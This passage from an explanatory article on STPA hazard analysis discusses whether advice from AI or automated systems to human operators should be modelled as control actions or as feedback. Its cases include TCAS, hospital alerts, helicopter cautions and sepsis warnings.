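# Is AI advice to a human operator a control action or feedback in STPA?

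## What do "control action" and "feedback" mean in STPA?

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is a hazard analysis method that represents a system as a set of controllers, which may be people, organisations or programs. It uses separate arrows for the commands they send and the information they receive. A command is a control action, and information that a controller uses to observe what it controls is feedback. If an AI system in a chemical plant tells an operator to open a valve, the analyst must choose an arrow for that message. The message is worded as a command, but the operator may be free to ignore it and may treat it as another instrument reading.

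Most of the definitions below come from the *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018), the main guide to the method.

### Accidents as a control problem

STPA is based on an accident model called STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), in which losses result from inadequate control. Component failure is one of several ways control can become inadequate. Older techniques such as fault tree analysis instead explain accidents mainly as chains of component failures.

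Leveson (2026), in *A powerful new approach to loss prevention*, illustrates the difference with the 2014 explosion at the Shell Moerdijk chemical plant in the Netherlands. Operators were restarting the plant after a maintenance stop and warming the reactors with ethylbenzene. The ethylbenzene reacted with the catalyst, which both designers and operators had thought impossible, and gas built up. When the liquid in a separation vessel rose too high, an automatic protection system closed the path to the flare, trapping the gas. The operators had meanwhile added heat, because they thought the reactor was starting too slowly and no instrument showed them how fast the temperature was rising. The pressure rose too quickly for the relief devices, and the reactor exploded. The protection devices had all worked as designed, but the design, the work instructions and the information reaching the operators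 were together not enough to keep the pressure within its limit.

An STPA analysis looks for such gaps in four steps:

1. The analysts name the losses they want to prevent, such as deaths or damage to an aircraft, and the hazards behind them. A hazard is a state of the whole system that will lead to a loss in the worst surrounding conditions. Inverting a hazard gives a safety constraint, a condition that must hold if the hazard is not to arise.
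2. They draw the control structure, a diagram of the controllers, the processes they control and the information passing between them.
3. They take each control action in the diagram and ask when it would lead to a hazard. The answers are unsafe control actions (UCAs).
4. They write loss scenarios, which explain why a UCA would occur, or why a safe control action would not take effect properly.

Analysts examine only control actions in step 3 and don't examine feedback closely until step 4. Whether they draw the AI system's message as a control action arrow or a feedback arrow therefore determines when they first examine it closely.

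### Once round the loop

Leveson and Thomas teach STPA using the example of an airliner's wheel brakes. A computer called the Brake System Control Unit (BSCU) includes an Autobrake function that applies the brakes on landing or when the crew abandon a takeoff.

Before landing, the crew arm the Autobrake. At touchdown, switches on the landing gear detect the aircraft's weight and send the unit a signal, which is feedback. The unit updates its process model, its stored picture of the aircraft and the surroundings, from "in flight" to "landed". Its control algorithm, the procedure that turns that picture into decisions, then selects the Brake command, which is the control action. The brakes, which are the controlled process, slow the wheels, and wheel-speed readings return to the unit as new feedback. If the readings indicate a skid, the unit pulses the brakes.

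The same loop describes a person. A pilot's process model is a mental model, and training, procedures and experience shape the control algorithm.

Analysts design such a loop by working backwards from a responsibility, which is something a component must do so that the safety constraints hold. For example, the BSCU must pulse the brakes in a skid, so its process model must include whether the aircraft is skidding. To determine that, it needs wheel speeds and data from an inertial sensor. On this approach, feedback is whatever information a controller needs to carry out its responsibilities.

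The crew command manual braking by pressing the brake pedal, and Leveson and Thomas treat manual braking as a control action. Yet their table of the BSCU's information needs lists "Brake pedal applied" under feedback. The pilot presses the pedal to give a command, which the computer receives as an input that updates its process model. Advice to an operator raises the same difficulty, except that the machine sends the signal and the person receives it.

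Some of the looseness comes from the definitions. Leveson and Thomas formally define a loss, a hazard, a UCA and a loss scenario, but in their chapter on the basic method they explain "control action" and "feedback" only through the loop. Other writers have filled in the wording:

- The Eclipse Trustable Software Framework's *RAFIA STPA glossary*, written for software projects, describes a control action as an interaction by which a controller controls a process, or another controller, in order to meet defined goals.
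- *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) has the shorter gloss "directives or commands", and counts agents built on large language models among the possible controllers.
- Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, a study of AI coding agents inside a developer's own organisation, separate the two by direction: control actions go from the controller to the controlled process, and feedback comes back.

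All three define the message by its role between sender and receiver, so an imperative verb alone does not make it a control action.

In March 2025, SAE International issued J3307, a 42-page cross-industry standard for STPA, but it is unconfirmed whether J3307 defines "control action" or "feedback" differently from the Handbook. The standard defines the method's terminology, according to SAE's official summary page, *System Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) Standard for All Industries* (2025), and SAE calls it a "universal definition of STPA" in a longer abstract, but neither text includes the definitions. Vernacchia (2025), the chair of SAE's STPA task force, presented the standard on the day of its release in *The First Cross-Industry STPA Standard*. Those slides also omit the definitions, though they show that the four major steps remain. Work published since then shows no sign of a change.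 Leveson's 2026 article describes the same loop and cites the 2018 Handbook for the method, and Carlucci and colleagues also refer readers to the Handbook. An analyst who has to show compliance with J3307 should still check its definitions.

### How a control action can be unsafe

Leveson and Thomas list four ways a control action can lead to a hazard, and they say the list is provably complete. The Autobrake provides an example of each.

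| Way of being unsafe | Autobrake example |
|---|---|
| Not providing it leads to a hazard | No Brake command during the landing roll, although the unit is armed |
| Providing it leads to a hazard | A Brake command during a normal takeoff |
| It comes too early, too late or in the wrong order | A Brake command too long after touchdown |
| It stops too soon or lasts too long | Braking ends before the aircraft has slowed to taxi speed |

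The second row also covers wrong amounts and wrong directions, such as braking too weakly or harder on one side than the other. The last row applies only to actions with a duration.

A UCA has five parts: the source, the type, the control action, the context and a link to the hazard. In "BSCU Autobrake provides Brake command during a normal takeoff [H-4.3]", the source is the Autobrake, the type is "provides", the control action is the Brake command and the context is a normal takeoff. The link, [H-4.3], refers to the hazard of deceleration after V1, the speed by which the crew must decide whether to abandon the takeoff.

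A UCA must specify the context that makes the command unsafe, since a command that was unsafe in every context would never have been included in the design. The context must describe the actual conditions. "Autobrake provides Brake command when it incorrectly believes the aircraft is landing" is a badly written UCA because the false belief is a cause, and causes belong in step 4. A UCA does not have to end in disaster. The crew might notice the braking at once and switch the unit off, but the analyst still keeps the entry because STPA is a worst-case method.

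Analysts write UCAs for people as they do for machines. The Handbook includes one in which the flight crew does not power off the BSCU when the braking system behaves abnormally. In the chemical plant, a UCA for the operator might be "Operator does not open the relief valve while reactor pressure is above its limit." The analyst can write this UCA regardless of how the diagram shows the AI system's message, because opening the valve is the operator's own control action.

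### Why it would happen

In step 4 of the Handbook's method, analysts ask why a UCA would occur and why a control action would fail to take effect properly. Each question has two parts, so *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (2025) counts four subtypes of scenario. In *STPA Step 4 Building Formal Scenarios*, Thomas (2024) turned the four parts into named classes, each with a fixed template. Vernacchia's slides give this scheme as an example of the improvements that practitioners are expected to keep up with under J3307.

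Suppose an aircraft has landed and does not slow down enough. Scenarios from the Handbook fit Thomas's classes like this:

| Class of loss scenario | What goes wrong | Brake example |
|---|---|---|
| Inadequate controller behaviour | The inputs correctly show the situation, but the controller acts unsafely | The Autobrake computer fails during the landing roll and sends no command |
| Inadequate feedback or information | The inputs do not show the situation | The wheels skim over a wet runway without spinning up, so the unit gets no sign of touchdown |
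| Inadequate control execution | The controller acts safely, but the process does not receive the action as sent | A wiring error stops the Brake command from reaching the actuator |
| Inadequate process behaviour | The process receives the right action but does not respond as it should | The brakes come on, but the wheels slide on the wet runway |

In the second row, the wet runway interferes with the information the computer needs before it can act, and in the fourth, it interferes with the effect of a correct action. A better way of sensing touchdown would help only with the problem in the second row.

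The second class in Thomas's scheme covers "feedback or other inputs", so the analysis covers a misleading message to an operator even if nobody has called it a command. Thomas also examines feedback for much the same faults as a control action: it can be absent, present when it should not be, mistimed, or applied for too long or too short a time.

The first class also matters, because good information does not guarantee a good decision. In one Handbook scenario, the crew received a correct indication that the BSCU had a fault but left the unit on because their procedures did not include switching it off.

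### Which way the arrows run

Vertical position in a control structure represents authority. Each controller is drawn above whatever it controls, with control actions pointing down and feedback pointing up. Leveson links this to ordinary management, where a controller's control actions represent its authority and feedback helps provide accountability.

The same component can be both a controller and a controlled process. The BSCU controls the wheel brakes, but the crew control the BSCU by arming it, disarming it and cutting its power, and it reports its faults up to them as feedback. In the Handbook's aviation diagram, air traffic control sits above the flight crew and sends instructions down to them as control actions. A message to a person can therefore be either feedback or a control action.

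Arrows can also carry what Leveson and Thomas call other information, which is communication that is neither control nor feedback. Two controllers at the same level may exchange it, and the analyst can then draw the arrow horizontally. Thomas's general picture of a controller shows control actions, feedback and other information as separate inputs, each of which can affect the decision.

An arrow shows only that the system has a way to send the information. The message may not arrive, may be wrong or may be ignored. Leveson and Thomas warn against confusing control with obedience, since a pilot may disregard an air traffic instruction for good reason and the instruction is still a control action. So the operator's freedom to refuse does not by itself turn the AI system's message into feedback.

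The operator's action on the valve is a control action and points down in the diagram, while the pressure readings that come back are feedback and point up. The diagram's conventions allow the AI adviser to go in any of three places. If it sits above the operator, its message "open the valve" is a control action, and the operator is a controlled process for that message. This is the advice-as-command model. If the adviser sits below the operator, as equipment the operator supervises, its message is feedback and points up. If it sits beside the operator, it sends other information. In the last two cases the message only informs a decision that belongs to the operator, and together they make up the advice-as-feedback model. Leveson and Thomas choose among the three placements by looking at purpose, supervision and authority, though they also think that a mistake about who controls whom seldom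 changes the results much.

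## How have STPA analysts modelled advice to people?

Published analyses differ, even within the MIT group that developed STPA. In 2004 Leveson classed a collision-avoidance device's instructions to pilots as control actions. In later analyses, she and her co-authors classed cockpit warnings as feedback. In the group's 2025 study of hospital software, alerts are control actions in one set of tables and feedback in another.

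### Collision avoidance: advice as a control action

TCAS II (Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System) is a device on airliners that detects other aircraft and tells the pilots how to avoid one that comes too close. *Model-Based Analysis of Socio-Technical Risk* (Leveson, 2004) used it as its first worked example of STPA. TCAS II combined people with automation, and the research organisation MITRE had already made a thorough fault tree of it for the US Federal Aviation Administration. Leveson named six hazards, including a controlled manoeuvre into the ground and interference with air traffic control, but analysed only the hazard of TCAS causing or contributing to a near mid-air collision, defined as two controlled aircraft breaking the minimum separation standards.

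TCAS gives the pilot the positions of nearby aircraft and resolution advisories (RAs), which are escape manoeuvres such as "descend", "don't descend" or "increase rate of climb to 2,500 feet per minute". Leveson calls the RAs the control actions of TCAS but does not apply that label to the traffic positions, so one device can send a pilot both control actions and other information. Advisories from air traffic controllers are control actions too.

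Leveson gives no argument for this classification, although it is not the obvious one. The paper elsewhere distinguishes automation that issues commands directly to a process from automation that only assists human decisions. In this analysis the pilot flies every manoeuvre, so TCAS would seem to be the second kind.

Because an RA is a control action, Leveson can check it for the four ways of being inadequate, then turn each answer into a constraint on the device:

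| Inadequate control by TCAS | Constraint on TCAS |
|---|---|
| The aircraft are on a near-collision course and TCAS gives no RA that avoids it | It must give RAs that avoid near mid-air collisions |
| The aircraft are close together and TCAS gives an RA that reduces their vertical separation | It must not give RAs that reduce vertical separation |
| The aircraft are on a near-collision course and the RA comes too late | It must give the RA while the pilot still has time to act |
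| TCAS removes an RA too soon | It must keep the RA until the danger has passed |

The third constraint is a requirement on the machine, but it depends on how fast the pilot receiving its advice reacts. Leveson notes that a human factors analysis would have to establish how much time the pilot needs.

The pilot has a separate list of inadequate control actions:

1. The pilot takes no action to avoid a near collision.
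2. The pilot takes an action that does not avoid it.
3. The pilot takes an action that causes a near collision that would not otherwise have occurred.
4. The pilot takes an action that could have worked, but takes it too late.
5. The pilot starts an avoiding action and stops it too soon.

These entries describe what the pilot does with the aircraft, and none mentions the RA. A pilot could commit the third by following a bad RA and the first despite a perfect one, so Leveson needs both lists.

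For the fifth entry, Leveson considers automating the manoeuvre. The pilot could then no longer stop it too soon, but the software could, and the software would also become more complicated. Leveson does not pursue the idea further because the example takes TCAS as it already exists.

In analysing how a command might fail to take effect, Leveson calls the pilot the "actuator" for RAs, meaning the part of the loop that carries out the command. The aircraft's control systems are the actuators for the pilot's commands. On this view, a slow pilot response is a delay in TCAS's control loop. An RA can also fail because it requires more than the aircraft can do, so TCAS needs information about the aircraft's performance limits.

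But the pilot is still a controller with a mental model. Leveson says this model must cover the pilot's own aircraft, any threatening aircraft, the operating state of TCAS and any current advisory. An RA is thus a command when TCAS issues it and part of the pilot's mental model once the pilot receives it, as with the brake pedal.

Treating TCAS as a controller also leads the analyst to its inputs and logic. A missing RA has several possible causes:

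- TCAS gives no RA if either aircraft is on the ground, so a wrong judgement about that would silence it.
- It may fail to classify the other aircraft as a threat. It calculates range from the time a radio message takes to go out and back, and delays or measurement errors can distort the result.
- It gives no RAs below 500 feet above the ground, so as not to interfere with landings. If a pilot restarts it in flight and its altitude begins at a default value of zero, it will give none until its own altimeter supplies a reading. The pilot may meanwhile believe that it is working normally.

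Air traffic controllers advise the same pilot, but in the control structure they receive no information about which RA the pilot has received. Conflicting advice could then lead to a collision, as it did over Überlingen in Germany in 2002. Leveson suggests that designers might require pilots always to follow TCAS. Not following the RA when it conflicts with the controller's advice would then itself be added to the pilot's list of inadequate control actions.

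### What the 2011 book kept

*Engineering a Safer World* (Leveson, 2011), a book-length account of STAMP and STPA, keeps the treatment of collision avoidance but gives it only a short passage in the explanation of unsafe control actions. The worked tables there cover a door interlock on a high-energy power source and a fictional missile defence system. In Leveson's example of a control action that stops too soon, a collision avoidance system tells a pilot to climb or descend, and the aircraft may still collide if "the climb or descend control action" ends early.

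The passage does not make clear whose control action this is. It could be TCAS withdrawing its instruction early (fourth on the device's 2004 list) or the pilot levelling off early (fifth on the pilot's 2004 list). The passage supports the 2004 classification but does not clearly restate it.

The book also widened the first type of unsafe control action in the general list. In 2004 this was a required control action that a controller does not provide, and in 2011 it became one that "is not provided or is not followed". Under the 2011 wording, an analyst could record a pilot's refusal of an RA as a failure of the RA itself. The Handbook later returned to "not providing", so the refusal belongs under the pilot's own control actions or in the loss scenarios.

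In the interlock example, people reaching into the power source would probably assume that opening the door had cut the power. Leveson proposes a light that shows whether it has, and describes the light as additional feedback. A plausible reason for treating the light differently from the collision-avoidance device is that the light shows a state, whereas the device specifies a manoeuvre, though Leveson does not give this reason there.

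### Hospital alerts: both kinds at once

Clinical decision support software checks patients' records against stored rules, warns doctors and nurses about problems such as harmful drug interactions, and can recommend treatment. In *System Safety for Health Information Technology Report*, Thomas, Kim and colleagues (2025) applied STPA to the software that the US Department of Veterans Affairs uses with its Oracle health record system. The department has about 4,000 rules. Thomas and Leveson were both on the team, so the study is good evidence of how STPA's developers now handle advice.

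The team describes the software as a controller, alongside clinicians, the health IT team that writes the rules and the clinical councils that request them. It gives the software six control actions: create a hard stop, generate an alert, suppress an alert, send an alert to a colleague covering for the original recipient, recommend a dosage and substitute a value for a parameter. A hard stop blocks a clinical action, such as submitting an order.

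Four of them have entries such as these:

| Control action by the software | Unsafe when not provided | Unsafe when provided | Unsafe timing or duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Create hard stop | A provider without the required authorisation can go ahead | It blocks a medically necessary treatment | It comes after the clinician has signed and submitted the order |
| Generate an alert | No alert appears when the server is too slow or short of computing power | The alert concerns a clinically irrelevant issue | It disappears before the provider can acknowledge it |
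| Suppress alert | The alert continues after a provider has documented a reason for overriding it | The alert stays hidden because someone overrode it once, although it should fire again | Suppression continues after the patient's condition has changed |
| Recommend dosage | The software erases complex dosages when a user switches tabs before finishing the order | It recommends the wrong dosage when a user types a decimal without a leading zero | No entry |

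Separating "generate" from "suppress" helps the analysis because an alert can do harm either by failing to appear or by returning after a clinician has dealt with it. The timing entries for alerts and hard stops still have placeholders where a number of seconds should go. As with the TCAS timing constraint, someone has to find out how quickly the recipient needs the message.

The entry about server capacity is not well formed because it gives a reason why the alert would not appear, but not the medical situation that makes its absence dangerous. Under the Handbook's rule, the server problem belongs in a loss scenario. A later version of the analysis has a better entry, in which the software does not generate an alert when medications are contraindicated, meaning the patient should not take them together.

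The clinicians have their own table, with control actions for treating patients, ordering tests, entering data and ordering treatment from internal or external providers. Its UCAs include:

- A clinician provides treatment that has a known negative interaction with a known patient condition.
- A clinician does not order a test that standard practice recommends for a documented symptom.
- A clinician enters patient data in a form that cannot trigger the necessary rules and alerts.
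- A clinician orders a necessary treatment from an internal provider who cannot supply it.

Thomas and colleagues treat alerts as feedback in the scenarios explaining these UCAs. For the harmful treatment, one group of scenarios assumes that the clinician has feedback showing the interaction. The clinician may dismiss it out of habit, because alerts appear constantly and clinicians override most of them, or may miss its importance because serious and trivial alerts look alike. A second group assumes that the clinician has no such feedback. For example, another provider may have coded a drug differently, so the software does not detect the conflict and shows no alert.

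The missing test has the same structure. A clinician may see the recommendation but distrust it because earlier rule changes produced incorrect alerts. Or the rule may not fire for everyone, so a trainee might not see the alert that a fully qualified doctor would see when doing the same task.

The diagram of the control structure helps to explain how an alert can be both kinds of message. Thomas, Kim and colleagues, in *The Deeper Causes Behind Alert Fatigue in Automated Systems*, a set of slides on the same study, place the decision support software inside the electronic health record. The record in turn sits inside the wider health information system. Their labels describe these exchanges:

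| Between | Sent in one direction | Sent in the other |
|---|---|---|
| Decision support software and health record | Create an alert or warning, create a hard stop, trigger follow-up tasks | Patient data, including data that clinicians entered |
| Clinicians and health information system | Treatment, medications, tests, procedures, alert overrides | Medical history, alerts and warnings, recommendations |

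The layout implies that the software sends the record a control action to create an alert, and that the record then sends the alert to the clinician as feedback, although neither the report nor the slides state the arrow directions in words. On this reading, the AI system in the chemical plant would command a screen to display "open the valve", and the operator would receive the display as feedback.

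The hard stop fits this arrangement more easily than the alert does. The software commands the record to block an order, and the record then does not submit it. The block doesn't depend on the clinician's agreement, because it acts on the order itself. A clinician can sometimes override it by documenting a justification, and one UCA concerns a hard stop that remains in place after the clinician has done so.

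"Recommend dosage" is less clear. The report lists it as a control action, but the diagram in the slides has no matching label between the software and the record, only "Recommendations" going to clinicians. Both UCAs for "Recommend dosage" describe the software mishandling an order form, so the team may have thought of the form as what the software controls. The slides describe the diagram as an incomplete summary, so the label may simply have been left out.

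There is a similar gap in the treatment of clinicians' responses to alerts. The diagram includes "alert overrides" among the things clinicians send, but the clinicians' UCA table has no row for them. The report lists dismissing a correct warning as an explanation for unsafe treatment. It says that its UCA lists are not exhaustive, and an analyst could add the row without changing the diagram.

One programming flaw appears in both parts of the analysis. The software compares a newly ordered drug with the drugs already in the patient's record, but not with other drugs in the same order. Thomas and colleagues use this flaw in the slides to explain why the software fails to generate an alert, and in the report to explain why a clinician prescribes two conflicting drugs without receiving a warning. They add in the report that a pharmacist might notice the conflict, but not if the patient collects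 the drugs from different pharmacies.

A presentation from the same project, given six months before the report, did not give the software this role. *Hazard Analysis of Health Information Systems Using System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA)* (Kim, 2025) grouped alerts with status, history and patient information as messages reaching clinicians. Its example UCAs concerned only the health IT team, such as the team not creating an alert for an overdue laboratory test. The report gave the software its own control action for generating alerts, separate from the team's writing of the rules. An analyst can then distinguish a rule that nobody wrote from a sound rule that did not fire.

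Kim also points out that the absence of an alert can mislead the health IT team, who may wrongly assume that the rule is working as intended.

### Cockpit warnings: feedback in the text, control actions in the table

In *A New Approach to Hazard Analysis for Rotorcraft*, Abrecht, Arterburn and colleagues (2016) applied STPA to the warning, caution and advisory system of the UH-60MU, a version of the US Army's Black Hawk helicopter with electronic flight controls. The system uses a master warning panel, cockpit displays, tones and spoken warnings. The helicopter has more than 200 warnings, cautions and advisories, too many for a demonstration project, so they analysed only those about the electrical and flight control systems.

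The paper treats these messages as feedback in its description of the control structure. The crew receive audio warnings, displays and warning lights, and use them to update their mental models of the aircraft. In one UCA, batteries are the only source of direct current, and the crew do not switch off enough mission equipment to leave time for a safe landing. They may not know that they are running on batteries alone, because the warning system has failed or other messages have masked the relevant caution. The paper proposes that the crew must always receive feedback in this condition, and that designers check whether the priority order of messages could hide important information.

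The helicopter paper also uses "feedback" for a message that would tell the pilots what to do, much as an RA does, rather than report a status. In another scenario, the flight control computers fail to give the pilots "feedback" to stop increasing the collective, the lever that changes the pitch of all the main rotor blades together. Leveson, who co-wrote the paper, called the TCAS instruction a control action in 2004.

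The paper's sample UCA table departs from this language by listing "Electrical Cautions ON" as a control action with three UCAs. In these UCAs, the crew-alerting system does not display an electrical caution when the conditions for one exist, displays one when they do not, or displays one too late for the crew to recover the aircraft. These correspond to the missing, harmful and late RAs in the TCAS analysis. Abrecht and colleagues mark the fourth type, stopping too soon or lasting too long, as not applicable. That seems questionable, since a caution could disappear before the crew had read it, and the hospital study includes such an entry for alerts.

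The paper does not explain why a caution is feedback in the text and a control action in the table. The row's name suggests that, much as in the hospital diagram, the control action is the alerting system's command to switch the caution on, and the illuminated caution is the feedback the crew receive. The paper reports 126 UCAs in total but groups them by pair of components, so the totals do not show how many concern messages to the crew.

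### Separation data: information for the crew's decision

An analysis of the In-Trail Procedure, used by aircraft crossing oceans, comes closer to treating advice purely as feedback. Without radar coverage, air traffic controllers normally keep these aircraft far apart, which can prevent one from climbing or descending past another. The procedure lets an aircraft pass through an occupied flight level with less than the standard separation. The crew use onboard equipment to decide whether conditions are safe, and air traffic control must approve the manoeuvre.

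Fleming, Leveson and Placke (2013), in *Assuring Safety of NextGen Procedures*, describe the equipment as providing information to the crew. They give no reason for choosing that arrow, but the choice follows the division of work in the procedure, in which the equipment supplies data about one or two reference aircraft and the crew judge whether the criteria are met. The published UCA table covers the crew's control actions and has none for the equipment.

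For example, the crew can carry out the procedure without approval, when its criteria are not met, or with the wrong climb rate. They can level off above or below the requested flight level, continue when the situation has become dangerous, or abandon the manoeuvre unnecessarily. If the equipment misreports the distance to another aircraft, the analyst records the crew's decision to go ahead as the UCA and the false reading as a possible cause.

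This analysis can still produce a requirement on the source of information. Fleming and colleagues list nine constraints for the flight crew, and the last is that the crew must receive positive notification when they reach the requested flight level. Some other part of the system has to satisfy that constraint by notifying the crew, even though the table contains no UCA for failing to notify them.

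The same paper also includes advice as part of the context that makes someone else's command unsafe. In a separate analysis of future air traffic control, one UCA is a command from the ground that conflicts with an RA on board. The analyst can find this conflict without deciding whether the RA is a control action or feedback.

### The arrows compared

These analyses all come from Leveson's research group or its collaborators, so they cannot show how common each choice of arrow is across industry. Most also give no reason for their choice. The hospital and helicopter studies show that an analyst can give an adviser its own UCAs without treating its message to the operator as a command. Both examine how the adviser could issue a bad message, but treat the message that reaches the person as feedback.

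| System | Message | Arrow used | Did the adviser get its own UCAs? |
|---|---|---|---|
| TCAS, 2004 | Resolution advisory | Control action to the pilot | Yes, four |
| Veterans Affairs software | Alert | Control action to the health record, then apparently feedback to the clinician | Yes |
| Veterans Affairs software | Hard stop | Control action to the health record | Yes |
| UH-60MU helicopter | Electrical caution | Feedback in the text, control action in the UCA table | Yes, three |
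| In-Trail Procedure equipment | Separation data | Information to the crew | None in the published table |

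## What makes a message a command?

Most published analyses don't explain their choice of arrow, but the Handbook gives three criteria: purpose, supervision and authority. Leveson and Thomas discuss them when they address how an analyst works out who controls whom.

### The Handbook's tests

It is often obvious that a message is a command, as when a supervisor instructs a subordinate or a computer commands a valve to open. Control can also be less direct. Managers control staff by setting priorities, and airlines control pilots through standard operating procedures.

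A message can influence its receiver without being a command. A command, which is a control action, can cause a valve to open, and a high temperature reading, which is feedback, can cause a controller to turn on a fan. An analyst therefore can't classify the AI system's "open the valve" by whether the operator usually opens the valve afterwards.

Obedience also doesn't determine whether a message is a command. Designers may not want people to obey every control action, because a refusal can prevent a loss in a situation nobody expected. Advice doesn't become a command just because people usually follow it.

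Purpose is a more useful criterion for telling commands from feedback. Control involves making decisions to achieve a goal. A component such as a wheel-speed sensor can provide feedback without being aware of any higher goal or responsible for one.

Control also typically involves supervision. A controller monitors the components below it, is better placed than they are to judge the effects of their actions, and guides them or intervenes when necessary. Controllers higher in the diagram have broader goals. The brake computer has to brake when the aircraft lands, while the crew decide when to land and try to avoid a rough landing. Air traffic control keeps many aircraft apart and the traffic moving, and a crew may not know how their own flight contributes to that.

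Finally, control is closely related to authority. Air traffic controllers issue instructions that pilots generally must obey, and pilots cannot give controllers orders. When a pilot declares an emergency, controllers have to respond, but Leveson and Thomas still call the declaration feedback. Pilots have final authority over their own aircraft but not over air traffic control.

The emergency declaration is a helpful precedent for AI advice because it shows that a message can require a response without being a command, as long as the recipient decides what the response will be.

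Leveson and Thomas do not say which test takes precedence if the tests conflict. Their drawing convention is stricter than their discussion, because height in the diagram always represents authority. A glossary from the Finnish research organisation VTT makes authority part of the definition: a controller sends control actions to a controlled process or to "a controller with less authority". An operator is a controller, so under this definition an adviser's advice could be a control action only if the adviser had more authority than the operator.

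### Six messages to one operator

Suppose the pressure is rising in the chemical plant's reactor. The table below applies the three tests to six messages the operator might receive. The Handbook has no such table, and some of the entries are debatable.

| Message | Does it come from a decision towards a goal? | Does the sender supervise the operator? | Does the sender have authority over the operator? | Likely arrow |
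|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor reading: "Pressure 11 bar" | No | No | No | Feedback |
| Alarm: "Pressure high" | Barely; an engineer chose the threshold | No | No, unless a procedure attaches an action to it | Feedback |
| Ranked list of options | Yes; the ranking needs a goal | No | No | Feedback or other information |
| Single recommendation: "Open the relief valve" | Yes | Only if the system checks what the operator does next | No | Feedback or other information |
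| The same recommendation, which staff must follow | Yes | Only if the system checks what the operator does next | Yes, through plant policy | Control action |
| Instruction from an AI agent with an assigned goal | Yes | Often | Only if the plant has granted it | The tests disagree |

Replacing a ranked list with a single recommendation probably increases the system's influence, since the operator no longer sees the alternatives, but it doesn't give the system any authority. In an example from *Defining Collaborative Control Interactions Using Systems Theory* (Kopeikin, Leveson and Neogi, 2023), a program managing a fleet of drones proposes a course of action to a human operator. The proposal serves a goal, but the control action in the paper's diagram is the operator's approval. The paper's sample unsafe control action is that the operator approves the plan too late, when it no longer meets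 the mission's objectives. One cause the paper gives is that the program revises its plan so often that the operator is always reviewing a new one.

The single-recommendation row is open to dispute because Leveson earlier treated TCAS advisories as control actions. Such an advisory may feel more like an order because the pilot has seconds to react and no plan to approve, but the Handbook's tests do not include urgency.

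The last row is the hardest. An AI agent is a program that plans and carries out steps towards a goal. Suppose the plant manager tells an agent to bring the reactor back to full production by the evening. The agent tells the operator to open a valve, watches the pressure, tells the operator to close the valve and then asks for more heat. It makes purposeful decisions and follows up on what the operator does, much as an air traffic controller would. Yet the manager may have given it no authority over the operator, who can ignore it or switch it off. In that case the operator supervises the agent that is directing the work.

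The reverse conflict is also possible. If staff must shut down the reactor whenever a simple pressure alarm sounds, the alarm has authority but little purpose of its own.

The drawing convention favours authority as the criterion for placing the agent, because putting it above the operator means that it has authority over the operator. If it has none, the diagram is wrong. An analyst who moves the agent down should still account for the conflict between its responsibility and its lack of authority. In their chapter on organisations, Leveson and Thomas add responsibility, authority and accountability to the basic control loop, and expect the model to specify all three for each function. The agent in this example is responsible for a production target that it can reach only through the operator, over whom it has no authority. The operator may also wonder whether refusing the agent amounts to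 refusing the manager who set the target. The analysis should include that uncertainty because it could affect what happens when the pressure rises.

### A sepsis alert for preterm infants

Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024) ran into this problem when they adapted STPA for AI systems in *From Silos to Systems*. One of their three case studies was an early warning system, under development at a hospital in the Netherlands, that predicts late-onset sepsis in preterm infants before a clinician suspects it. Late-onset sepsis is a dangerous illness that begins after the first week of life, when an infant picks up bacteria from its surroundings.

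The illness is hard to diagnose because its symptoms resemble those of other conditions in newborns. Laboratory tests such as blood cultures are of limited help because they detect the disease only once it is well advanced. Clinicians often prescribe antibiotics early, on suspicion, but these can have side effects. Both a missing alarm and a false alarm can therefore harm an infant.

Rismani and colleagues drew two diagrams of how a hospital might use the system. Both contained the physician, the medical laboratory, the infant and the warning system, and left out nurses and parents for simplicity.

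- In the first diagram, physicians do not have to use the system. The physician is at the top and receives alarms as feedback. There are two control actions, both the physician's: ordering a blood culture from the laboratory, and diagnosing and prescribing for the infant.
- In the second diagram, the hospital requires physicians to use the system. The system moves above the physician, and its alarm of high risk becomes a third control action.

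Their list of twelve UCAs follows the second diagram. It includes failing to raise an alarm when the risk is high, raising a false alarm, raising one late and raising too many. But their loss scenarios describe a missing or late alarm as a problem with feedback to the physician, so the alarm is treated as both a command and feedback, as it was in the Veterans Affairs study.

There are two diagrams because Rismani and colleagues define a control action as a constraint that a controller puts on a controlled process. A warning constrains physicians, and is therefore a control action, only if they have to use it. If they can choose whether to use it, it is feedback. Their guideline is to work out the hierarchy by asking which part of the system constrains which. The answer depends on how people use the technology, so the same system could sit above the physicians in one hospital and below them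 in another.

This test is simpler than the Handbook's because it doesn't consider purpose or supervision. Under it, a hospital can turn an alarm from feedback into a control action without changing the software. Suppose a ward treats the alarm as optional, and management then rules that every alarm must lead to a blood culture. The program still uses the same data and threshold and displays the same words, but physicians can no longer decide against the culture, so the alarm has become a control action. An analyst who had only the software's documentation would not know about the change. A hospital that issues such a rule should therefore revisit its STPA diagram at the same time, just as it would after a software update.

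Roles can also change faster than policies do. Kopeikin and colleagues define nine kinds of collaboration, including "dynamic authority" and "dynamic hierarchy", in which authority or position changes while the system is running. Across 101 interactions described in the aerospace literature, they found more complex collaboration in systems not yet in service than in those already in use. They caution that their sample does not represent all systems.

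The sepsis case has two weaknesses as evidence. First, the system was running in shadow mode: it made predictions for research, and clinicians did not use them in diagnosis. Nobody had mandated its use, so the second diagram describes a hypothetical hospital. Second, Rismani and colleagues say that a clinician will always make a decision based on the system's output. If so, it is unclear how much discretion "required to use" takes away from the physician. It could mean having to read the alarm or having to order the test.

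### What hospitals require of staff

Sepsis alerts for other patients are already in routine use, and hospitals attach quite different duties to them. These four examples go roughly from the loosest to the strictest:

- **Give a reason.** At UCLA Health, emergency nurses who receive a sepsis alert can choose among buttons for acknowledging it. One states that the nurse will screen the patient again and stops the alert from reappearing for two hours. Another states that treatment is already in progress and stops it for six hours.
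- **Evaluate the patient.** An intensive care nurse at a Kaiser Permanente hospital in California told the magazine in Scientific American's *AI enters the exam room* that staff must evaluate every alert from a central monitoring team. The nurse estimated that about half were false positives. Kaiser Permanente said that decisions remain with the care teams.
- **Notify someone.** Northern Light Health's *Possible Adult Sepsis Alerts* (2025) gives hospital nurses two tasks when an alert appears: notify the provider, who will direct the patient's care, and document having done so.
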